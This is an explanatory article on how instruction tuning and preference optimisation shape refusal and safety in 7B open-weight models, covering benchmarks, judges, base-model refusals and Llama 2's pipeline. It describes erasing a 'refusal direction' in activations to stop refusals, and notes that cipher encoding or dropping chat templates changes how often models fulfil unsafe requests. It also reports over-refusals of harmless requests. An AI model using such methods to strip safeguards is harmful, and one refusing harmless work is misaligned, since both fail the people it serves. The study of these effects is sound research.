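# How instruction tuning and preference optimisation change safety and refusal in open-weight 7B language models

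## Base models, tuned models and the scores used to compare them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers usually build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which only continues the text it receives. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations (instruction tuning) and on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimisation). This second phase also changes how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how much toxic or false text it produces.

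Outsiders can study this change in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Many developers publish a base model and its tuned counterpart, so researchers can ask both the same questions. Much of this work uses models with about seven billion (7B) parameters.

### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, it repeatedly predicts the next token of a real document, and an optimiser adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters, and the base checkpoint is the copy from the end of pretraining, before any training as an assistant. Pretraining does not separate a user's question from a reply.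 A base checkpoint given a question may answer it, or may add more questions like it, since web pages also contain lists of questions.

Most developers have since adapted a pipeline that OpenAI set out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained its base model, GPT-3, to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or instruction tuning. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the SFT model wrote answers to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Training on human preferences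 in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*OpenRLHF* (2024), which documents an open-source framework for such training, gives the SFT loss token by token. In the notation used from here on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the example answer, $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before it, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to that token. Training lowers the loss by making the example answer more probable. Touvron and colleagues set the loss on the prompt's tokens to zero, so only the answer's tokens contribute. The model learns to refuse from example answers, just as it learns to write poems and recipes. In one of Meta's examples, an annotator asks for a brutal insult full of swearing, then writes the polite refusal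 that the model should learn to give.

### The two ways of learning from preferences

The reward model needs pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $D$ the set of comparisons, $r_\phi$ the reward model with parameters $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. PPO then adjusts the language model to maximise

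$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{x},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

The prompts $x$ come from a prompt set $D_x$, and the answers $y$ come from the model in training. $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The logarithm of the ratio grows when the model gives an answer much more probability than the SFT model did. Averaged over the model's own answers, it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalised, and Meta used 0.01 for the 7B model. Without the penalty, a model can drift into text that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. The last term, with weight $\gamma$, mixes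 in ordinary text $z$ from the pretraining data $D_{\text{pre}}$ to preserve skills the model already had. Plain PPO sets $\gamma$ to zero.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. They began with the objective above, without the $\gamma$ term, and wrote down its exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for an answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales:

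$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the reward loss uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

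$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\Delta_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of an answer above its value in the reference model.

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the frozen SFT model, and $\beta$ again controls how far the trained model moves from it. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the quantity inside $\sigma$ is zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, raising the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowering that of the rejected answer by 5 increases the quantity inside $\sigma$ to 1 and reduces the loss to about 0.31. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most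 influence on the parameter updates.

DPO needs a model that already answers prompts. When Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) skipped SFT in one *Zephyr* experiment with Mistral 7B, the resulting model performed terribly in conversation.

None of these formulas contains a term for harm. A model learns to refuse only to the extent that the example answers show refusals or the preference labels favour them, and a developer can choose data that do neither. When OpenAI's 2022 team collected training data, it prioritised helpfulness to the user, even when the user asked for something potentially harmful. It asked its contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

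The current pipeline has more stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the models of the Allen Institute for AI, which published the checkpoint from every stage. The 7B model went through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion selected tokens and a further stage with long documents. SFT and DPO followed, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check many of the answers, for instance to a mathematics problem. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. The base checkpoint of a recent model has therefore been trained on more assistant-style text than the name suggests, and comparing base and tuned versions may understate the total effect of such text.

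### What the scores measure

Seven kinds of score recur in comparisons of base and tuned models.

| Score | What goes in | Who or what judges | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Harmful requests | A list of phrases, or a judge model | Higher |
| Unsafe rate | Harmful requests | A judge model or human raters | Lower |
| False refusal rate | Harmless requests, often with alarming words | A list of phrases, or a judge model | Lower |
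| Toxicity | Sentences about minority groups | A trained classifier | Lower |
| Truthfulness | Questions that invite popular misconceptions | People, a judge model, or a comparison of fixed answers | Higher |
| Instruction following | Requests with checkable constraints | A program | Higher |
| Chat quality | Questions with a follow-up | GPT-4, with marks from 1 to 10 | Higher |

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The unsafe rate is the share of answers to such requests that give real help with the harm. The two rates add up to roughly 100% for a well-tuned assistant, but they can add up to much less for a base model, which may ramble, change the subject or repeat the question without either refusing or helping.

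If a base model receives 100 harmful requests, declines 10, gives useful help on 35 and writes irrelevant text for the other 55, its refusal rate is 10% and its unsafe rate is 35%. A researcher who looks only for apologies would count the 55 irrelevant replies as successes and report 90 successful requests, while one who looks only for harmful content might count them as refusals and report 65 refusals.

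*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 440 unsafe requests, ten on each of 44 topics. It labels an answer "fulfillment" when the answer contains substantial content that helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology, and labels everything else "refusal". The tuned model Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 fulfilled 67% of the plain requests but none after the researchers enciphered them with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. Most models could not read the ciphers and often replied with nonsense, which counts as refusal, so Mistral's drop to zero does not show that it had become more careful.

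Missing answers cause a similar distortion. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested VibeThinker-3B, a small model whose training emphasises step-by-step reasoning, on 1,200 harmful prompts. It reached a final answer on only 63.8% of them, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting every missing answer as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%.

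Short answers can also make a model look cautious. Meta's human raters scored answers from 1 to 5, with 1 and 2 for safety violations and 3 for answers that were safe but unhelpful or otherwise seriously flawed. The Falcon model, which tended to reply in a sentence or two, had few violations but received many 3s.

### Keyword lists and judge models

The simplest way to measure refusal is to search each answer for stock phrases. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) still does this, counting an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase on a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The share of answers without such a phrase is the "attack success rate". *XSTest* (2023) checks only the opening of an answer, using a list that includes "as an ai" and "no,". Unlike this check, a search of the whole text counts a short story as a refusal if a character says "I'm sorry" partway through.

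Both versions miss refusals in unusual wording and count answers that apologise and then comply as refusals. Partly trained models do give such answers. Meta's testers found that the earliest versions of Llama 2-Chat tended to give unsafe answers without comment, while slightly later ones would call a topic inappropriate and then explain it anyway. The latest versions no longer did this.

Xie and colleagues tested how closely automatic scoring methods agree with human labels. Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 answers by hand, and 4,400 of these labels served as the test set. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Keyword matching scored 37.3, GPT-4o with instructions but no fine-tuning scored 78.9, and a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on 2,640 of the human labels scored 81.0. The Mistral model took about 11 seconds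 to score the benchmark once, compared with 260 for GPT-4o.

Some of the small judge's advantage comes from its training data, which shared the test's annotators, requests and rule for what counts as fulfilment. WildGuard, a classifier that other researchers had trained for general safety work, scored only 60.6 on this test, which may reflect a different rule as well as more mistakes. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B Instruct to reason before judging, its safety training led it to decline the task, and its agreement fell to −50.8.

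Keyword counts are therefore most useful alongside a second measure. *Safety Offset Learning* adds a judge model's score from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applies both a refusal detector and WildGuard to the same answers from SFT and DPO checkpoints. It studies refusal erosion, the percentage-point fall in the refusal rate from the SFT checkpoint to the checkpoint after the next training stage. Such a change can be interpreted fairly safely when the same judge has scored both checkpoints, but Latif and colleagues warn against treating absolute rates from different judges as interchangeable.

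Tuned models are designed to take input in a chat template, the fixed text markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Gemma models fulfilled 7 to 30 percentage points more of the unsafe requests when these markers were missing.

### False refusal, toxicity and instruction following

A model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so a refusal test also needs prompts that a model should answer. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes XSTest as pairing safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer, with unsafe prompts. A false refusal is a refusal of a safe prompt. GPT-4 grades each answer as compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and an answer that only suggests alternatives counts as a full refusal. In an example from outside this test, Llama 2-Chat declined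 to provide a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, on the grounds that crack is an illegal drug.

Toxicity is different from harmful help. ToxiGen is a collection of toxic and harmless sentences that mention 13 minority groups. In Meta's version of the test, a model receives these sentences as prompts, and the score is the percentage of its outputs that a trained classifier labels toxic. A polite guide to tax fraud would not raise this score. Xie and colleagues in effect tested this difference when they used Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, to judge whether answers fulfilled unsafe requests. Its agreement with people was 1.1, close to chance.

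Toxicity figures also depend on the test. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) has a model continue each sentence opening five times and records only the worst Perspective score, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score is not comparable with a ToxiGen percentage.

Two further scores show whether tuning produced a usable assistant. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum of 400 words. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of IFEval's four accuracy scores. Two give the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction, and two give the share of individual instructions it followed. Each pair has a strict version and a loose version, which forgives small departures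 such as an extra introductory line. IFEval is now easy for strong models. Ettinger and colleagues report 93.8 for their 32B reasoning model and add a harder test, IFBench, on which it scores 68.1.

MT-Bench tests open conversation with 160 questions in eight areas, including writing, mathematics and roleplay. Each opening question has a set follow-up. GPT-4 marks every reply from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average. Neither test measures safety. A model that has become better at following instructions may well follow harmful ones better too, so these scores should be read alongside the refusal and unsafe rates.

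### One truthfulness test, two formats

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories that tempt people and language models into common errors. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help. Models learn such errors in pretraining, because a good text predictor will repeat a myth that appears in many documents. The largest models tested were generally the least truthful, and Lin, Hilton and Evans expected other training objectives to improve truthfulness more than greater size would.

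In the main version of TruthfulQA, the model writes answers, and either people or a fine-tuned GPT-3 model judge them. The GPT-3 judge is 90 to 96% accurate on answers from models absent from its training data. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% for truthfulness by always replying "No comment". The researchers therefore also record whether each answer is informative.

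In the multiple-choice version, a program computes the probability the model assigns to each of several ready-made answers, some true and some false. The score depends on how much of that probability falls on the true answers. Because the model doesn't write an answer, it can't hedge, explain or decline.

The two TruthfulQA formats can give the same model very different scores. Touvron and colleagues let Llama 2-Chat 70B write its answers and found 64.14% of them both truthful and informative. Tunstall and colleagues report a score of 44.92 for the same model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face that used the multiple-choice version. Their own 7B model, Zephyr, scored 57.44 on the leaderboard. Comparing Touvron and colleagues' figure for Llama with the leaderboard figure for Zephyr would put Llama almost 7 points ahead, but Llama was 12.5 points behind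 when both were scored in the leaderboard's format. Li and colleagues use another variant, in which the model reads four or five options and must name the correct one. A TruthfulQA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the format, and only scores from the same format can show what tuning did.

### Why the 7B model became the standard test bed

Researchers study 7B models mainly because they take relatively little compute to train and run. Meta used 184,320 GPU hours to pretrain Llama 2 7B and 1,720,320, more than nine times as many, for the 70B version. Tuning takes far less. Tunstall and colleagues' training runs on Mistral 7B typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 data-centre GPUs, which put controlled experiments within reach of a university group. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill about 14 gigabytes, so a single high-end consumer graphics card can run the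 finished model. These models also converse well enough for their refusals to be meaningful. The best-known are Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Zephyr, from 2023, and Gemma 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, from 2024. Later models have long outperformed them, but they remain the most thoroughly measured pairs of base and tuned models. Their results are best read as history, with OLMo 3 7B, from late 2025, as the guide to more recent practice.

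## How often base models refuse before any tuning

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested three base models, which had no training as assistants, and found that on average they refused about half of the harmful requests they received. In 2024 researchers commonly assumed that refusal developed only during fine-tuning.

### Refusal rates of base and tuned models

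Kissane and colleagues tested three base models, Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They ran the same test on a chat model built on each base model, which for LLaMA 1 was Vicuna 7B. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry".

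The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. The researchers also read the answers, because a phrase list can miss refusals, especially from base models. In a follow-up, they tested Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a public text collection called the Pile. It often wrote nonsense, but it refused 13% of the harmful requests.

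The post also mentions earlier evidence on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. GPT-4 rated 68.6% of the Llama 2 base model's answers and 85.4% of the Gemma base model's answers unsafe, against 0% and 2.1% for the tuned versions. The base models' other answers (31.4% and 14.6%) include irrelevant text, so these figures are best read as upper limits on the refusal rate. Kissane and colleagues learned from correspondence with one of the paper's authors that some of these other answers were refusals.

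Two later papers tested newer models of similar size. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used 100 requests from AdvBench, another public set, and looked for refusal phrases at the start of each answer. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) used 200 requests from GuidedBench.

| Model | Requests | Base model refused | Tuned model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
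| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 21% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GuidedBench | 47.5% | 96% |
| Ministral 3 8B | GuidedBench | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | GuidedBench | 97.5% | 100% |

The base version of Qwen3.5 9B refused almost everything, so tuning could add only 2.5 points. Two papers reported very different refusal rates for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but their rates for the tuned version differed by only 2 points. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends much more on how researchers measure it than a tuned model's does.

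### The refusal direction

A higher refusal rate after tuning could mean that tuning strengthened a mechanism the base model already had, or that it built a new one. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by looking inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

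$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{h}(x)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the activation vector for prompt $x$ at one layer and one token position. The researchers computed a candidate $\mathbf{v}$ for every layer and for each template token after the instruction. The refusal direction is the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing little else.

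There are two ways to test what the direction $\mathbf{v}$ does. Adding it to the activations $\mathbf{h}$, $\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{v}$, moves those of a harmless prompt towards those of a harmful one. Erasing it, $\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}\hat{\mathbf{v}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$, removes the part of the activations along $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, which is $\mathbf{v}$ scaled to length 1. For example, if $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ were $(1,0)$, the activations $(3,4)$ would become $(0,4)$. In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing the direction largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. With the direction added, the tuned Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

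Kissane and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each base model and from its chat version, then tested both directions on the base model. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, adding either direction raised the refusal rate for harmful requests above 88%, and erasing either one almost eliminated refusals. The base models thus already responded to the chat models' refusal direction, and the researchers concluded that tuning in these two families mostly strengthens a mechanism learned in pretraining.

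Results for LLaMA 1 7B were less consistent. Its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. Adding either model's refusal direction still produced more refusals, but the base model's own direction often produced "incompetent refusals", which state that the model doesn't understand the request or can't help. Erasing the direction barely changed the base model's refusal rate. In Vicuna, erasing Vicuna's own direction reduced refusals, but erasing the base model's did not. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes repeated the instruction, which may account for part of the difference.

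Du and colleagues then tested the reverse transfer, from base to tuned models. Erasing the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but erasing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. Adding the tuned model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%. In a version with supervised fine-tuning alone, adding the base direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but erasing it had no effect on refusals of harmful ones. Du and colleagues also found limited transfer from base to tuned models in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, where Kissane and colleagues had found that the chat direction worked on the base model.

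These results are compatible, because a base model can respond to the tuned model's direction even though the tuned model no longer relies on the base model's. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how similar the two directions are in OLMo 3 7B. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.155. This is low, though 95% of comparable random directions scored below 0.07. The similarity hardly changed over 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, so further pretraining was not gradually building the tuned model's mechanism.

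Pretraining therefore seems to give many models some tendency to refuse, and tuning adds much that is new. The claim that tuning only amplifies what the base model has learned fits Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 better than Llama or OLMo 3. Even for Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5, the claim rests on transfer in one direction.

### Why an untuned model refuses

One possible source of these refusals is ChatGPT. After its release in November 2022, people posted many of its answers online, including refusals, and later pretraining data could contain them. This may be why the base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 often sound like chat models when they refuse. It cannot explain why LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, because all of LLaMA 1's web data dates from before the release. The rest of its data, including books and code, made up less than 10% of the total and probably contained no ChatGPT refusals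 either. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020.

Developers also choose what goes into pretraining, a point raised repeatedly in the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*. Google filtered Gemma 2's data to reduce unsafe text. If a filter removes harmful answers but keeps refusals, refusals make up a larger share of the replies to harmful requests in the training data. One commenter guessed that this mattered more for Gemma than ChatGPT text did. The commenter later dropped filtering as the main explanation because of the LLaMA 1 result, but still thought it could help explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

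For Qwen, the more likely cause is instruction data. Alibaba wrote in its report on Qwen2, the next generation, that it had mixed instruction data into pretraining, as it had for earlier Qwen models. It had also used existing Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. Such a model, like OLMo 3, is trained on assistant-style text before tuning begins.

Another commenter doubted that the three models were true base models, suspecting that their developers had given them some safety tuning before release, and suggested testing Pythia, whose training is public. The researchers replied that LLaMA 1 7B did seem to be a pure base model, but agreed that they knew less about the other two and added this to the post's limitations. They also ran the Pythia test, and the result changed the commenter's mind "somewhat", although the commenter could not find refusals like Pythia's in the Pile.

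Ordinary web text may be enough to produce some refusals. One author suggested that people online very often write things like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to". This would account for the incompetent refusals of LLaMA 1, but it does not by itself explain why the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and only 3% of harmless ones. Other commenters explained the difference by noting that a base model continues a text, and in a text where someone asks an assistant for help with a crime, the assistant will plausibly decline. One of them added that a base model would probably predict less scrupulous behaviour from a "henchman". Researchers could test this idea by changing the label in the prompt.

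More than one of these explanations may be true, and the mix probably differs between model families. Experiments that change only the pretraining data give firmer evidence that this data matters. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues that model refusals. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding safety reflections to the pretraining text cut a base model's rate of harmful completions from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in a second version. Unless a developer publishes its pretraining data, outsiders cannot tell how much of a base model's refusal rate comes from such deliberate choices.

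### How the prompt changes a base model's score

A base model may never have been trained on a chat template, so researchers must choose how to format the request. Kissane and colleagues made a different choice for each model. Qwen1.5 handled its chat template well, perhaps because its pretraining included instruction data. Gemma 2 mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so they added colons to its template and changed the label for the reply from "model" to "assistant". Gemma's base and chat versions therefore received slightly different prompts. If base models refuse because they are playing the part of an assistant, the new label may have raised the refusal rate.

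The LLaMA 1 test omitted Vicuna's system prompt, a short text placed before the conversation, so that the base model would not learn the assistant's role from it. In the Pythia follow-up, the base model refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt had only plain labels for the user and the assistant, and all of them when Vicuna's system prompt was added.

That system prompt introduces a curious user and an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", and it does not mention harm or refusal. Many of Pythia's refusals were incompetent, so the 100% figure doesn't show that the model had become good at recognising harm. A fair test would also give the model harmless requests with the same system prompt, to see whether it refused those too.

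This makes comparisons of base and tuned models harder to interpret. If both receive the chat template, the base model's score partly reflects its unfamiliarity with the format. If each receives the prompt that suits it best, the difference between their scores reflects the prompts as well as the training. The size of the gap is uncertain even for a single model. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is 77 percentage points in Du and colleagues' test and 48.5 in the GuidedBench test.

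Kissane and colleagues advise against reading much into a base model's exact refusal rate, since small edits to a prompt can change the model's answers considerably. The finding that tuned models refuse more is more reliable than the size of the gap, because it held for every pair in the table above. A careful comparison would try several prompts on the base model, report the range of refusal rates, and include harmless requests with each prompt.

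### A few examples in place of tuning

If one sentence about an assistant can change a base model this much, a longer prompt might replace tuning altogether. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a method called URIAL, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts the same text of about 1,000 tokens before every question. The text describes a good assistant and gives three example questions with carefully written answers.

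The test set contained 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to the ordinary requests for helpfulness and other qualities, and ChatGPT scored their answers to the harmful requests for safety. Both used a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, question only | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B base, examples retrieved for each question | 3.98 | 2.17 |
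| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL with 8 examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B (tuned) | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B base, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.57 | 4.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (tuned) | 4.36 | 4.75 |

With three examples in the prompt, the Mistral base model beat its tuned version on both scores, and the Llama 2 base model came close to its tuned version. But the prompt, which comes before every question, also instructs the model not to write anything harmful, unethical or illegal, and allows it to decline controversial topics. One of the three examples is a request for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, followed by a polite refusal.

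The Llama 2 scores suggest that this content matters. Examples retrieved from general instruction data raised helpfulness by almost a point but left safety at 2.17. URIAL raised helpfulness only a little further but roughly doubled the safety score. It also changed the style of the answers, so the safety content may not explain the whole gain. The version with eight examples, including one more safety example, raised safety again but slightly lowered helpfulness. A base model can evidently refuse well when the prompt shows it how, but these scores are little evidence of how often it would refuse without those examples.

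Lin and colleagues had designed URIAL after comparing base and tuned models token by token. They generated answers with Llama 2-Chat 7B and checked how the base model ranked each token at its position. The base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", or parts of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The differences were largest near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that tuning is largely "superficial", teaching the style of an assistant while relying on knowledge from pretraining.

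When Qi and colleagues forced base models to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the unsafe rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. The base models could already continue a refusal but rarely started one. Tuning can therefore make a model look much safer largely by changing its first few words, a difference that would barely show in a count of changed tokens.

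URIAL's helpfulness results were weaker on MT-Bench, which Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues used in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). Llama 2 7B with URIAL averaged 4.83 out of 10, against 6.53 for the tuned version. The first release of Mistral 7B came closer to its tuned version, with 6.67 against 6.85, but the second release scored 6.27 against 7.64. URIAL did particularly badly on follow-up questions, where Llama 2 scored 3.91, compared with 5.75 on opening questions. This may be because none of URIAL's examples contains a second question.

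Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's apparent success came from the decoding settings Lin and colleagues had used, which were greedy decoding with a penalty for repeated text. With those settings and no examples, the second Mistral base model scored 6.61 on opening questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, while the tuned model's score barely changed. Kissane and colleagues also used greedy decoding, so their base models might refuse at a different rate under the more random settings that many chat products use.

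## Llama 2 7B and Llama 2-Chat: tuning aimed at safety

Meta released Llama 2 and its tuned version, Llama 2-Chat, in July 2023. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the English documents in the pretraining data as probably toxic. Meta chose to leave toxic text in, partly to keep the base model useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, so most of the safety work took place during tuning. Touvron and colleagues describe a pipeline that addressed safety at every stage. Qi and colleagues tested the two 7B versions and found that this work had a large effect.

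### Safety examples in supervised fine-tuning

Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data, then found that a few thousand carefully written examples worked better than millions from third parties. It stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. For the safety examples, annotators wrote prompts they thought would provoke an unsafe answer, and then wrote the safe answer the model should give.

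The annotators worked from a list of risks and a list of attack styles. The risks were crime, hateful or harmful behaviour (including self-harm), and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. The attack styles included false premises, misspellings, metaphor and role play. A good answer dealt with any immediate danger first, then explained the risks and, if possible, offered further information. Meta told annotators to put harmlessness before helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. OpenAI had put helpfulness first for its training data in 2022.

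After training on a few thousand safety examples, the model was already writing safe answers that were often more detailed than the annotators' own. Meta then stopped collecting example answers for safety and collected comparisons between answers instead.

### A separate reward model for safety

For these comparisons, annotators again wrote provocative prompts, then chose the safer of two answers from different versions of the model. In 18% of the comparisons, the preferred answer was safe and the other was not. Both answers were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%, so about a third of the comparisons showed only which of two unsafe answers was less bad. Meta left out any comparison in which an annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

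Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model might struggle when the two aims conflict. Annotators had also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen answer, and Meta added this to the reward loss as a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

The margin is largest when annotators called the preferred answer "significantly better" and zero when they could barely tell the two answers apart. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 with no margin but 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes the scores of clearly different answers further apart. The safety model's loss also included a term for distinguishing safe answers from unsafe ones, which raised the share of unsafe answers the model detected from 73.0% to 90.4%.

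The finished safety reward model agreed with annotators on 64.5% of Meta's safety comparisons. This figure is low mostly because of pairs with very similar answers. When one answer was clearly better, agreement was 94.3%.

During reinforcement learning, Meta combined the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$ with a simple rule:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if Meta had tagged } x \text{ as risky, or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\[2pt] R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

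On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. For the rest, the reward depended on whether Meta had tagged the prompt. One answer, which explained in detail how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up, scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its reward would be 0.21 if the prompt was tagged and 0.98 if it was not. PPO then used a rescaled version of this reward, minus the usual KL penalty.

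### Rejection sampling, PPO and context distillation

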